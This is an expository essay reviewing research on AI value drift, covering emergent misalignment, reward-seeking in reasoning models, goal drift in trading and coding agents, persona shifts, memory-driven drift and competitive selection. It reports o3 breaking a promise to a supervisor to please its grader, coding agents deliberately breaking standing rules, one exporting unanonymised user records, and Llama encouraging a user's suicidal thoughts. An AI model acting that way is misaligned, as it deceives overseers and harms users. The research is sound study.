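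The tests show that the conduct returned, but not that the original values did. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes an earlier study in which a mild penalty on the features linked to misalignment prevented it at first, but the model learned to get around the penalty on a second pass through the training data. Completely removing the persona's direction still worked on a second pass.

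These experiments put only a loose bound on *k*. If the reaction time is one complete lesson, *k* is below 1 for harmful lessons, because behavior changed noticeably before the lesson ended. For correct lessons, *k* is above 1, but the experiments set no upper limit because none of them taught a model hundreds of harmless subjects one after another.

### Where a model's stances come from

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier part of training and asked which stage of post-training sets a model's values. Post-training turns a model that has learned to predict text into an assistant. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In the second, preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one.

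The test had 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. Each time a model was tested, it answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the issue. The average probabilities for a topic were taken as the model's value on that topic. This measures stated opinions, so it has much the same weakness as a human survey. People who want the same things can disagree about immigration because they expect different consequences.

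Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances early in training. Fine-tuning a Llama model with three billion parameters on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised its average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38 within the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of artificial tasks, raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the average probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

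The difference comes from the data sets. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. People generally use either set to teach a model to follow instructions, so for a developer the new opinions were a side effect. But the model copied those opinions from the examples, so the change was directed, and it slowed down once the model matched them.

Preference training with two popular data sets did much less, and Bhatia and colleagues describe its effect as minimal to none. Their figures for one of the data sets are less reassuring than that. These are the largest changes in the probability of any stance, for three training methods:

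| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Climate change | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The average is 0.14. We can roughly estimate *k* from these numbers by taking one round of preference training as the reaction time and a change of 0.5 as noticeable. The change would reach 0.5 after about 4 rounds if each new round pushed stances the same way, or after about 13 if each pushed them in a random direction.

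That is the only estimate these experiments allow, and it is shaky, mainly because nobody ran further rounds of training. Most of the changes happened in the first half of training, so further rounds on similar data might add little. Taking the largest change in each case also exaggerates the movement, because it picks up noise. A round of training is not comparable to a human year in a new job, so the closeness of 4 and 13 to the illustrative human figure of 30 is not meaningful.

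Bhatia and colleagues suspected that preference training changed so little because the two answers in a pair usually differed in style and rarely in stance. To check, they generated opposing answers to 9,453 prompts and rewarded one side. The effect then depended heavily on the training method. When the data favoured support for immigration, the probability of support rose by 0.53 under DPO, by 0.15 under SimPO and not at all under PPO. When the data favoured opposition, DPO shifted the model only partially toward it.

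PPO penalises a model for departing from its state at the start of preference training, so the penalty acts like the pull in the random-step model. A weaker penalty let the stances move further. This does not show that PPO has a higher *k* than DPO, because the stances were what the model was being trained to change, and a model that kept them had failed to learn from the data. A proper test would need to show that a penalty protects values without slowing the model's learning of something else.

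### Reinforcement learning as a steady push

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automatic program, rewards a model's good answers. Developers now use it heavily to improve coding and reasoning. The training repeats the same kind of reward many thousands of times, so if it affects values at all, it would probably push them steadily in one direction.

A model that cares about doing the task and a model that cares about pleasing the grader will usually behave in the same way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them:

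1. Take two copies of a model.
2. Train one on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which describe a grader that rewards one thing and users or company leaders who want the opposite.
3. Train the other copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same task, and see whether their behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference.

The documents describe what others want but never show an AI system acting on it. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first trained models to please a particular party, such as users or company leaders. The method correctly identified which party each model had learned to please.

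They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points during a long run of reinforcement learning without safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest and can finish its task only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
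|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it predicted that honesty would be rewarded. Its sensitivity to the grader had grown. A test that measured only how often the model kept its word could have shown improvement or decline, depending on what the model predicted the test would reward.

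Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and company leaders, the results stayed flat or changed comparatively little, so general degradation from training is an unlikely explanation. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, that others had trained to cheat on tests for reward. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

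The same thing may be happening in newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's internal activity differs between environments that are easier and harder to cheat in. This difference grew over training, and so did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders.

The effect did not appear when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a small course project, but Olmo is also a learner and went through the same broad type of training. A push towards the grader probably depends on what the training environments reward and on how often the model already thinks about graders.

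### Why a habit spreads

Such a habit could take over through many small updates. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in one answer out of 10,000, those answers score slightly better, and each update therefore raises the odds of such an answer by 1%. The habit would appear in 1% of answers after 463 updates, half after 926, and 99% after 1,389.

Someone who tested this model over only the first 400 updates would find almost no change in its values and might conclude that they were stable, although the pressure was constant throughout. A short experiment can therefore badly overestimate *k*, even without noise.

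Varied training can also favour reward-seeking. Suppose the model practises in ten environments in turn, and some trick earns reward in only one of them, while thinking about how to please the grader earns reward in all ten. The odds of the trick grow by 1% on every tenth update, and the odds of thinking about the grader grow by 1% on every update. After 1,000 updates, the first have grown by a factor of 2.7 and the second by a factor of about 21,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion in its own toy model, where more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. With enough diversity, reward-seeking can dominate even if it starts out rarer.

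Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij wrote with colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to replace such stories with measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. If developers could measure these pressures early, they would not have to wait for a rare habit to become visible. The framework concerns selection among a model's answers. A trait can spread for as long as it earns more reward than the alternatives, and the speed need not be the same in every learner.

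Further training can also change a model's values in a direction that developers want. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes reinforcement learning on realistic conversations about subjects such as health, education and law, with rewards for honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. A small amount of this training produced evidence that the good conduct carried over to other situations. If a system kept learning in this way, the training would reinforce its values.

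These changes count as drift only if the earlier model would have objected to them. The commenter on Clymer and colleagues' essay objects to the word "drift" for a different reason, arguing that if developers reward a model for finishing tasks and it comes to care about finishing tasks, they got what they trained for. That reasonably describes the cause, but it doesn't make the result more stable, and o3 still let down the supervisor it had made a promise to.

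### Letting the model reward itself

In the experiments so far, the pressure to change came from outside the model. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, score each of its own answers from 0 to 9 with no criteria, and used that score as the training reward. Most of the 2,400 prompts were about the model itself, its welfare or moral dilemmas. Zhong did 60 runs of 600 updates each, all with the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order, and tested each run every 50 updates.

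The 60 runs produced very different models. Some claimed to have feelings in a human-like way, one expressed love for the universe, and others turned into party loyalists or produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. Before this training, the model always identified itself as Qwen. Afterwards, one version called itself Llama-3 and another called itself the Guardian Angel of China. Many of the claims about feelings mean little, because some models had started answering "yes" to almost any question.

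This looks like the random component that emergent misalignment lacks. But most models were largely consistent in their answers to different questions, so each run seems to have settled into its own character. Plausibly, small accidents early in training made some kind of answer slightly more common, the model scored that kind of answer highly, and the reward made it more common still. Training would then have pushed each model fairly steadily in one direction, with that direction varying randomly between runs.

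Such a model would be a problem for anyone estimating *k* from a single run. The change within that run looks directed, so an observer might look for a cause in the prompts. Only repeated runs show that the direction was random. Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project, and a model that scores itself by no standard is an extreme case. Still, the result suggests what could happen if what an agent learned depended mainly on its own judgment and nothing tied that judgment to its original values.

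### Several lessons in a row

The hypothesis is about a system that keeps learning one thing after another for years. Experiments that train a model on separate tasks in sequence come closest to this, but the sequences are short, and most of the experiments measure skills or internal activity rather than values.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied something like values in very simple agents. Each agent learned to find an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Twelve agents learned one goal, and 96 learned one goal and then a different one, with three million training steps for each. Brown and Young then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it went to first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, many of them new to the agent.

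The agents' choices were fairly coherent. When Brown and Young gave every object a single score for how much an agent seemed to want it, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. An agent that had first learned to seek one shape still favoured it after three million steps in which that shape earned no reward. If the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agent came to value that feature more strongly and learned less about the new shape. Reversing the order of the goals could therefore produce an agent with considerably different preferences.

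In these agents, further learning added to the old values instead of replacing them. This helps a designer whose first round of training instilled the right values, but it makes mistakes in that round harder to correct later. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, a few hundred examples removed the misalignment, perhaps because the language model could still return to its well-practised assistant character. The maze agents had at most two rounds of training, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the first goal would survive ten more.

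Skills have survived some longer sequences of training. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained models that control robots from images and written instructions, using reinforcement learning on one task after another with no special protection for earlier tasks. Forgetting stayed below 2%, and performance on earlier tasks sometimes improved. The results held when the researchers changed the order of the tasks, the simulated physics or the model. They agree with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning disturbs earlier abilities less than imitation does. However, low forgetting does not establish stable values, because a robot can retain every skill and use it for a different purpose.

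Where a model stores new knowledge can determine whether changes accumulate. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, taught language models seven tasks in succession and measured how much their internal responses to general mathematics and code changed. Some runs used LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices instead of the full set of weights. Others updated only a memory table, which the model uses to look up short sequences of text.

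With LoRA, the internal changes kept growing from task to task and reached 64% or 97% for mathematics, depending on the version. With the memory table, they reached 25% after the first task and stayed there. Seven independent random steps of that size would have added up to about 66% (25% × √7), and seven in the same direction to 175% (25% × 7). Whether change accumulated over the same tasks therefore depended on the learner's design.

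Wu measured representations, which can change a lot without affecting behaviour. Their overall change predicted forgetting poorly. The change in the model's responses to a task's own inputs since it learned that task was a much better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.85. A similar experiment on values would track a model's responses to moral dilemmas, or to chances to cheat, as it trained on hundreds of unrelated tasks. It could show whether *k* exists for a given design, and whether two designs share it.

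Until someone runs that experiment, the memory-table result is evidence only that a language model can learn new tasks while most of its network stays unchanged. The stored tasks can still interfere with one another inside the table.

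## Experiments: agents with fixed weights and growing memory

A language model's weights usually stay fixed after release, but the model can still learn while it works. It bases each answer on its context window, which holds its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of any tools it has used. For example, a user can explain the rules of an invented card game and then play it with the model. If the user starts a new conversation, the model is back in its original state and no longer knows the game.

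A model with fixed weights can react within seconds and still start its millionth task in the same state as its first, if its context is cleared between tasks. It therefore separates reacting from drifting, which the hypothesis links. But clearing the context removes useful lessons along with any drift, so developers often give an agent (a model that takes actions over many steps) notes to read at the start of later tasks. Those notes can bring back changed priorities as well as facts.

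Fixed weights also make one of Finnveden and colleagues' tests for drift practical, because a fresh copy can read a summary of the later copy's goals. It must be a summary because reading the later copy's entire context would put the fresh copy in the same state, and it would make the same judgments.

### Keeping to an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave the agent one goal, such as maximising profits, while news articles and emails pressed it towards another, such as cutting carbon emissions. The drift score was the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in a run without pressure, minus the share it invested that way under pressure. If the share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2.

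When the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 over 30 simulated quarters. Arike and colleagues then added a few sentences telling the agent that profit was its only goal and that it should ignore emissions, and the drift almost disappeared. The earlier drift may therefore have come from unclear instructions about how much weight to give the emails, rather than from a change in the agent's goal.

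In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profits as a step towards its real goal of cutting emissions, and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs, some of which included 64 quarters of pursuing profits and more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments). At most, it was a little slow to sell the old stocks. If *k* describes drift within a context at all, it differed between these two models by a factor of at least about four.

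Context length explained little of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one token repeated thousands of times, most models drifted much less. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. They took this as suggestive evidence that agents copy patterns from their own record.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 30 quarters under pressure, the newer models hardly drifted, while GPT-4o mini still did. The researchers then had the newer models take over partway through a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3 and the standard Gemini model continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

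Copying can also keep an agent's behaviour from changing. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the agent's instructed goal from profit to emissions after 15 quarters, but Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. An agent's record therefore tends to stabilise its existing behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is right.

Programming agents show a clearer rise in drift over time. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 tasks in random order, with a standing rule that favoured one value over another. Comments in the code contained arguments against the rule. When the rule favoured efficiency over security, GPT-5 mini deliberately broke it in none of the runs at the start and in all of them by the ninth task. The number of steps may not be the cause, because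 the agent had also read more of the comments by then.

It is doubtful whether this is value drift. GPT-5 mini's training taught it to care about security, whereas the rule about efficiency existed only in its context. Under pressure, the agent abandoned a temporary instruction in favour of a more permanent value. A hospital test by Menon and colleagues has the same ambiguity. The instructions put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, so an agent that "drifts" starts putting the sickest first, which the doctor would have approved of when younger. Grok Code Fast 1 is more worrying. Its rule was to protect privacy, but after reading comments about how useful the data was, it exported user records without anonymising them.

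### Leaving the usual character

An agent's behavior can change for many reasons, so researchers also look inside the model. One tool is the persona vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can compute one from a plain description of the trait by subtracting the model's average activity in one group of answers from its average activity in a contrasting group. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists the three traits in Anthropic's early work as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). Adding or subtracting such a vector changes a model's behavior, much as strengthening or suppressing the "toxic persona" feature did.

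In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that captures a model's usual character as a whole. They had three open models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. The assistant axis runs from the average of these roles to the model's normal manner. Anthropic associates the assistant end with helpful, professional human archetypes.

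The researchers then measured each model's position on this axis during conversations of up to 15 turns, in which another AI system played the user. The models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about the nature of AI. In one conversation, Llama ended up encouraging a distressed user's thoughts of suicide.

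The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis. Lu and colleagues concluded that this message mattered more than the model's previous position. The movement therefore did not behave like a random walk, in which each position depends on the last. A model that has drifted can move back when a user asks it to fix a spreadsheet, for example. But the user's messages also respond to the model's answers, so the two can still cause each other to drift.

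The chatbot experiments in *Drift No More?* fit this picture. Small open models had to keep rewriting a passage in a formal style while the user asked for something chattier. At each turn, the researchers measured how far the model's predictions were from those of GPT-4.1, then fitted a line relating the change at the next turn to the current distance:

change = *a* + *b* × (current distance)

If distances add up like a random walk, the slope *b* should be close to 0. If each turn's distance varies independently around a fixed level, *b* should be −1, because an unusually large distance is followed on average by an ordinary one. Without reminders, the fitted values were −1.05 for the larger Llama model and −1.43 for the smaller one. The researchers interpret the negative slope as a restoring force, but a value near −1 could simply mean that little carries over from one turn to the next. The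 test lasted only eight turns, so it could have missed slow drift.

Lu and colleagues also found a way to limit the movement, using a method they call activation capping. They choose a minimum position on the axis and raise the model's activity to that minimum whenever it falls below. With a minimum of 10, capping adds 3 to an activity of 7 and leaves an activity of 12 unchanged. They tested this in Qwen and Llama on prompts that provoke harmful answers by assigning the model a role. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability.

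The axis measures how far a model has moved from its usual character but gives little information about what it now values. Roles as different as an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, though the demon gave more harmful answers. A cap limits movement only in the direction it acts on, like the pull in the random-step model.

### Memory that outlasts the conversation

An agent that keeps notes between conversations is more like the learner in the hypothesis, because each conversation can affect the next. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) simulated 1,238 people whose values, such as traditional or secular ones, came from a worldwide survey. The agents talked in pairs about subjects such as retirement and farming, and each had about six conversations. After each conversation, the agent's memory received a summary that included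 an estimate of how the conversation had affected the agent's values.

Another AI model judged what each agent valued in its first two conversations and over its whole history. By the stricter measure, values drifted in 1.9% of the agents that ran on GPT-4o, 3.9% of those on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4% of those on a small Gemma model. More than half of the agents did not express their assigned values even in the first two conversations. Comparing the assigned values with the final ones would have made this initial failure look like drift.

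These figures allow a rough estimate of *k*, with one conversation as the reaction time. If agents kept drifting at the same rate, half of them would have drifted after about 150 further conversations with GPT-4o, or 44 with Gemma. These estimates are unreliable because they extrapolate so far from about four conversations. Judge errors could also explain some of the drift, and including the first two conversations in the whole history could hide some of it.

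The content of a memory matters more than its presence. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user with a trait such as thrift or impatience, then gave them tasks where that trait was irrelevant. Across eight models, the agents chose worse tool settings at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports a similar effect on flattery, with memory raising the average failure rate from 19.3% to between about 37.5% and 44.9%. These agents may still have been trying to serve the user but misjudged what the user wanted, which would be a mistaken belief rather than a new aim.

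Software that summarises an agent's long context to save space may also drop standing instructions that the agent had reliably obeyed while they were visible, as Chen (2026) found in *Governance Decay*. *SEABench* (2026) and similar work study the broader problem of agents whose own updates make them misaligned under ordinary pressure from users, without an attacker. *SEABench* calls this "endogenous misalignment".

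These changes can be sudden. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a customer-service test in which an agent's safety held steady as its memory grew, then collapsed at round 60. The researchers suggest that particular incidents can trigger such a collapse.

Suppose each conversation has a 1 in 60 chance of containing an incident that permanently changes the agent's priorities. The average wait is then 60 conversations. An agent that works ten times as fast will meet such an incident ten times as soon, as the hypothesis predicts. But an identical agent in a quieter job, where the chance is 1 in 6,000, has a *k* a hundred times higher. If drift depends on incidents, *k* depends on both the agent and its job, and no single value holds for every competitive learner.

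### Agents that influence one another

In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed five agents with fixed extreme views in a population of 104 and let them interact for up to five rounds. In an election scenario, the agents rated their attitudes on a seven-point scale. The average rating moved towards the extremists by 2.8 to 2.9 points when the agents ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen3.6-Plus, but by only 0.9 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

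This looks like extremely fast drift, but the extremists may not have caused most of it. Chen and colleagues compared the final attitudes with a survey from before the agents interacted, rather than with a population that discussed the election without extremists. In a similar test about a financial crisis, attitudes moved 2.80 points with one extremist and 2.83 with ten. One extremist may be enough to sway everyone, or the agents may have been reacting mainly to the crisis and to each other.

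A third test, which had a proper comparison group, had agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. With GPT-5.5, the cooperation rate was 95.4% in an ordinary population and 83.0% when some agents always betrayed. If there were five such agents, the other 99 cooperated about 87% of the time (83.0% × 104/99), a drop of about eight points. Some of that drop was probably retaliation, a change of tactics that a player might make without any change in values.

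### Which unit drifts

The hypothesis speaks of "a system", but someone who uses an AI product deals with several systems at once:

| Unit | How it learns | When its values can change |
|---|---|---|
| One running copy | From its context | During a conversation or task |
| An agent with lasting notes | From its context and notes | Throughout its working life |
| A model with fixed weights | It does not | Never |
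| A product line | Its developer trains new versions | Whenever a new version replaces the old one |

A running copy of a model may drift within a few turns, but the change ends when someone clears its context. A law student who starts a fresh copy each morning gets the original character back, even if the previous day's copy had drifted. Drift that would take years hardly matters for a copy that runs for ten minutes.

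An agent with lasting notes is the closest match to the learner in the hypothesis. *Artificial Id* (2026) distinguishes a long task, after which the agent stops, from persistent operation, in which its state carries over and shapes later work. An agent could spend three days on a task without operating persistently. Most of the evidence on drift within a context comes from single tasks, so we can infer little from it about an agent that keeps its notes for years.

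The model itself cannot drift while its weights stay fixed, because it is a fixed rule for responding to every possible context, like a policy in Everitt and colleagues' theorem. This does not refute the claim that learners must drift, because the weights are not learning. It also does not guarantee good conduct, since the same rule may produce helpful answers in one context and harmful ones in another.

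A product line's values can change even if no copy drifts. In January 2026, for example, Anthropic published a new constitution, which sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have. The developer decides on a change like this, and it may have little to do with what any model learned while in use. If a developer releases a new version every six months and each has noticeably different values, the product's drift timescale is six months. If the developer also needs six months to respond to changes in the world, *k* is 1. If another developer released versions just as often but aimed for the same values each time, *k* would depend on how accurately its training produced those values.

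A change between versions counts as value drift only if the earlier version would not have endorsed it. A developer that has kept the old weights can ask the earlier version, though a model trained to be agreeable might accept almost any proposal. The people who rely on the product may also care more about whether they would endorse the change themselves.

These units can also pass drift to one another. In the trading test, Menon and colleagues in effect replaced the model but kept its record, and several sound models inherited the previous model's drift. An organisation that moves its notes from each version to the next could have the same problem, even if every new version started with the right values. Discarding the notes would solve this, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

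The information stored in fixed weights becomes more outdated over time. By 2046, a model frozen in 2026 would have no information about the previous twenty years of science, law and news except what it read in its context or looked up as it worked. It could keep its original values that long, but it would have to do all its new learning through notes.

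## Economic and historical argument: whether competition forces values to drift

A company that still relied on a frozen 2026 model in 2046 would be competing with firms whose models had kept learning. It could let its own model learn too and pay for safeguards against drift, but then it would bear a cost that less careful firms avoid. The argument that competition forces values to drift has five premises:

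1. Keeping values stable costs something, either in slower learning or in safeguards.
2. Some rivals do not pay this cost.
3. The cost is large and lasting enough for those rivals to overtake the systems that pay it.
4. Nobody can make the rivals stop.
5. A system that falls behind loses the power to act on its values.

If all five are true, only systems that drift will stay powerful. This can happen even if nobody wants it, as long as careless systems grow faster than careful ones.

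The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Stability surely uses some resources, since even a backup copy takes up storage, but a small loss matters only if it compounds. Suppose careful and careless systems each start with half of an economy, and every time the careless ones double their resources, the careful ones manage nine tenths of a doubling. The careful systems' share falls to a third after 10 doublings and to about 1% after 66. That decline takes about 1,300 years if each doubling takes 20 years, or five and a half years if each takes a month. If the careful systems instead give up a tenth of their resources once, at the start, their share falls to 47% and stays there.

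Whether the delay from a real safeguard accumulates can depend on scheduling. Two developers might each need six months to build a new model, and one might also test every model for a month. If the careful developer starts building the next model while the tests run, it stays one month behind. But if each model helps build the next, and the careful developer won't use an untested model for that, its cycle lengthens to seven months. After seven years it has finished 12 models and its rival 14, and the gap keeps growing.

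### Drift within systems and selection among them

Competition can change which values prevail in a market through selection, even if no individual system's values drift. If programs that trade only for profit grow faster than programs that protect their customers' interests, the profit-only programs will eventually manage most of the money. Selection can reinforce drift within individual systems or counteract it.

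Adding selection to the random-step model of entangled values shows how much difference it can make. In a large population of rival systems, each system's values move every round by a random step, typically a tenth of a noticeable change *D*. The systems then grow at different rates, and those with the most profitable values grow fastest. If a system's values are at a distance *z* from the most profitable ones, its resources are multiplied by e^(−*z*²/2*W*), where a small *W* represents a market in which deviation sharply reduces a system's resources.

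If the values follow a bell curve with variance *V*, selection shrinks the variance to *VW*/(*V* + *W*), and the next round of random steps adds *a*². The two effects balance when

*V*² / (*V* + *W*) = *a*²

In each round, selection also moves the resource-weighted average a fraction *V*/(*V* + *W*) of the way towards the ideal. The table assumes that the most profitable values are 3*D* from the original ones and that the population has already reached its steady spread, if it has one.

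| Penalty for values *D* away from the ideal | Typical spread of values | Rounds until the average has moved by *D* |
|---|---|---|
| None | Keeps growing | Never, though a typical system moves that far in 100 |
| 0.5% of resources per round | About *D* | 41 |
| 39% of resources per round | About a third of *D* | 5 |

If the original values are the most profitable, the same selection keeps the average where it started and removes systems that stray. Competition can therefore speed up value change, give it a direction or suppress it, even when the learners and their random steps are the same. For a population, *k* depends on the market as well as on the learners.

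Selection also needs variety to act on. If no system's values ever drifted and nobody introduced systems with new values, competition could only select among the values that existed at the start.

### Hanson's view of value change

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *On Value Drift* (2018) that values have drifted throughout history in what looks like a random walk, with no obvious limit. He lists seven influences on this drift. Entrenched institutions slow it, growth gives civilisation more total influence over the world, and competition favours some values over others. Individuals change internally, cultures change together, and power passes at random from some agents to others. The seventh influence is the wider context, such as technology and wealth, on which the other six depend.

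Hanson adds that many of these processes run at roughly the pace of social change in general. That pace has risen in a few sudden jumps, such as the arrival of farming and of industry, so he expects value change to accelerate too. His argument resembles the hypothesis about drift, but it uses the speed of a whole society instead of one mind's reaction time. He offers no measurements to support this broad reading of history.

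Hanson's account of why values change also weakens the link between drift and learning. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he argues that new habits and attitudes come more from people adapting to new situations than from moral progress. If values follow circumstances, they should settle once circumstances do, even if people keep learning, whereas values on a random walk would keep drifting.

Hanson thinks it may be possible to build competitive AI systems with "protected values", stored in small, separate parts with spare copies and shielded from changes elsewhere. Such systems might drift much less internally. He still expects their values as a group to drift, because some systems will gain power and others will lose it. Suppose one AI system wants to build museums, another wants to restore forests, and each controls half of a country's budget. If good luck raises the museum builder's share to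 80%, the country's priorities change a great deal, but neither system has drifted. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to determine the future of a whole society, but it does not support the claim that every learner must drift. Hanson's protected systems are the kind of learner that would refute that claim.

Hanson discusses speed in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, where he is concerned with cultures drifting away from what he calls adaptive behaviour, such as having enough children to sustain a population. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes his condition for avoiding this, which is that there must be enough variety and selection relative to how fast the environment changes and how fast cultures drift internally. Hanson thinks today's world has too little variety and too little selection, at least for norms that whole cultures share.

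For digital minds, he measures everything relative to their faster economy, which might double every few months:

- **Selection** would probably be much stronger. Owners could copy workers faster than the economy grows, so wages would fall to subsistence and an unproductive culture could die out.
- **Variety** could go either way. Cheap travel and communication favour a single world culture, but different groups might handle the arrival of digital minds differently.
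- **Internal drift** would run at about the same natural rate, if digital minds inherit both our reluctance to change and our admiration for people who change things.

Suppose a noticeable cultural change now takes 30 years and the economy doubles every 20, so the change takes one and a half doublings. If that ratio held, the same change would take four and a half months in an economy that doubled every three months. But Hanson expects the ratio to hold only because he sees no reason for it to change, which is a much weaker ground than a mechanism that would keep it constant. He also allows for an exception, in which humans keep digital minds under strict control. He dislikes that prospect, partly because he thinks drift in the whole civilisation would continue until the digital minds revolted.

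In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson is more hopeful. He argues that people resist letting capitalism govern more of human life but may allow it to govern AI systems, and that market competition could then be strong enough to end cultural drift. He thinks this could fail if people love AI systems so much that they protect them from the market, or fear them so much that they tie them by law to human culture.

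This seems to contradict the hypothesis because the two use "drift" in different senses. Competition would stop cultures from wandering into habits that make them fail, but it would not preserve their original values. If the most successful values were far from the original ones, competition would move cultures towards them quickly, as in the last row of the table. One reader objects that "adaptive" could refer to a culture that spreads, people who have more children or an AI system that earns its owner more money. Another points out that the obvious adaptation for an AI culture would be to cut humans out. Both objections matter to someone who wants to preserve particular values, because a market rewards only what helps a system grow.

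### Minds that become too rigid to compete

*The Age of Em* also gives a reason to think competition would remove minds that stop changing. Hanson expects brains to become inflexible as they adapt to particular environments, even when they run on computers and do not age biologically. He argues that within a few subjective centuries, an emulated mind could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire to a slower speed. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he told Paula Klein that the useful career might last about one subjective century, which is about 37 calendar days at a thousand times human speed.

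By the rough Dutch estimate, people take about 41 years to move one standard deviation in their values, so a mind that worked for a century before retiring would have ample time to drift. But its employer could replace it with a younger copy of the same person. If that copy came from an old saved state, the employer would regain the original values as well as a younger mind's flexibility. Competition would then remove old minds without necessarily favouring new values.

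Hanson's general principle is that systems that adapt to one context become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, he responds to the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, who argues that long-lived software is a counterexample because it has grown more flexible with age. Programmers have patched the Apache web server for decades, and Linux, which began as a tool for one kind of personal computer, became the basis of Android phones.

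Hanson replies by distinguishing a system's architecture from its content, the parts that people can change without disturbing the rest. Software can last and grow if its core architecture suits a stable problem. Once a problem needs a different architecture, developers usually have to start again.

If Hanson is right about Linux, the example counts against the claim that competition forces values to drift. It would show that a system can keep its core fixed for decades, constantly add new content and still beat its rivals. Values stored in such a core might last just as long. The main threat to them would be a change in the environment that made the whole architecture obsolete, and how often that happens has little to do with how fast the system learns.

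Emulated minds might not become rigid at all. In *Can you think of exceptions?*, a reader of Hanson's blog argues that mental decline comes from the biology of ageing, as it does in muscles and livers, and that artificial neural networks do not seem to deteriorate. If so, a machine that did not become rigid could avoid being retired and replaced.

### Whether values and competitiveness can come apart

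Two systems with different final goals can behave identically for a long time. Suppose one AI-run company wants to build a cathedral and another wants to buy land for wolves. Both plan to reinvest all their profits for fifty years, and until then both need the same things, such as money, knowledge, reliable partners and protection from theft. Rivals and customers could not tell them apart by their conduct, so competition would not favour either goal.

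This works only for goals that can wait. If both companies earn 5% a year but the wolf company spends a fifth of its earnings on land each year, its capital grows by only 4% a year, and after a century it has 38% as much as the cathedral company. Competition therefore puts goals that require spending now, such as relieving today's pain, at a disadvantage.

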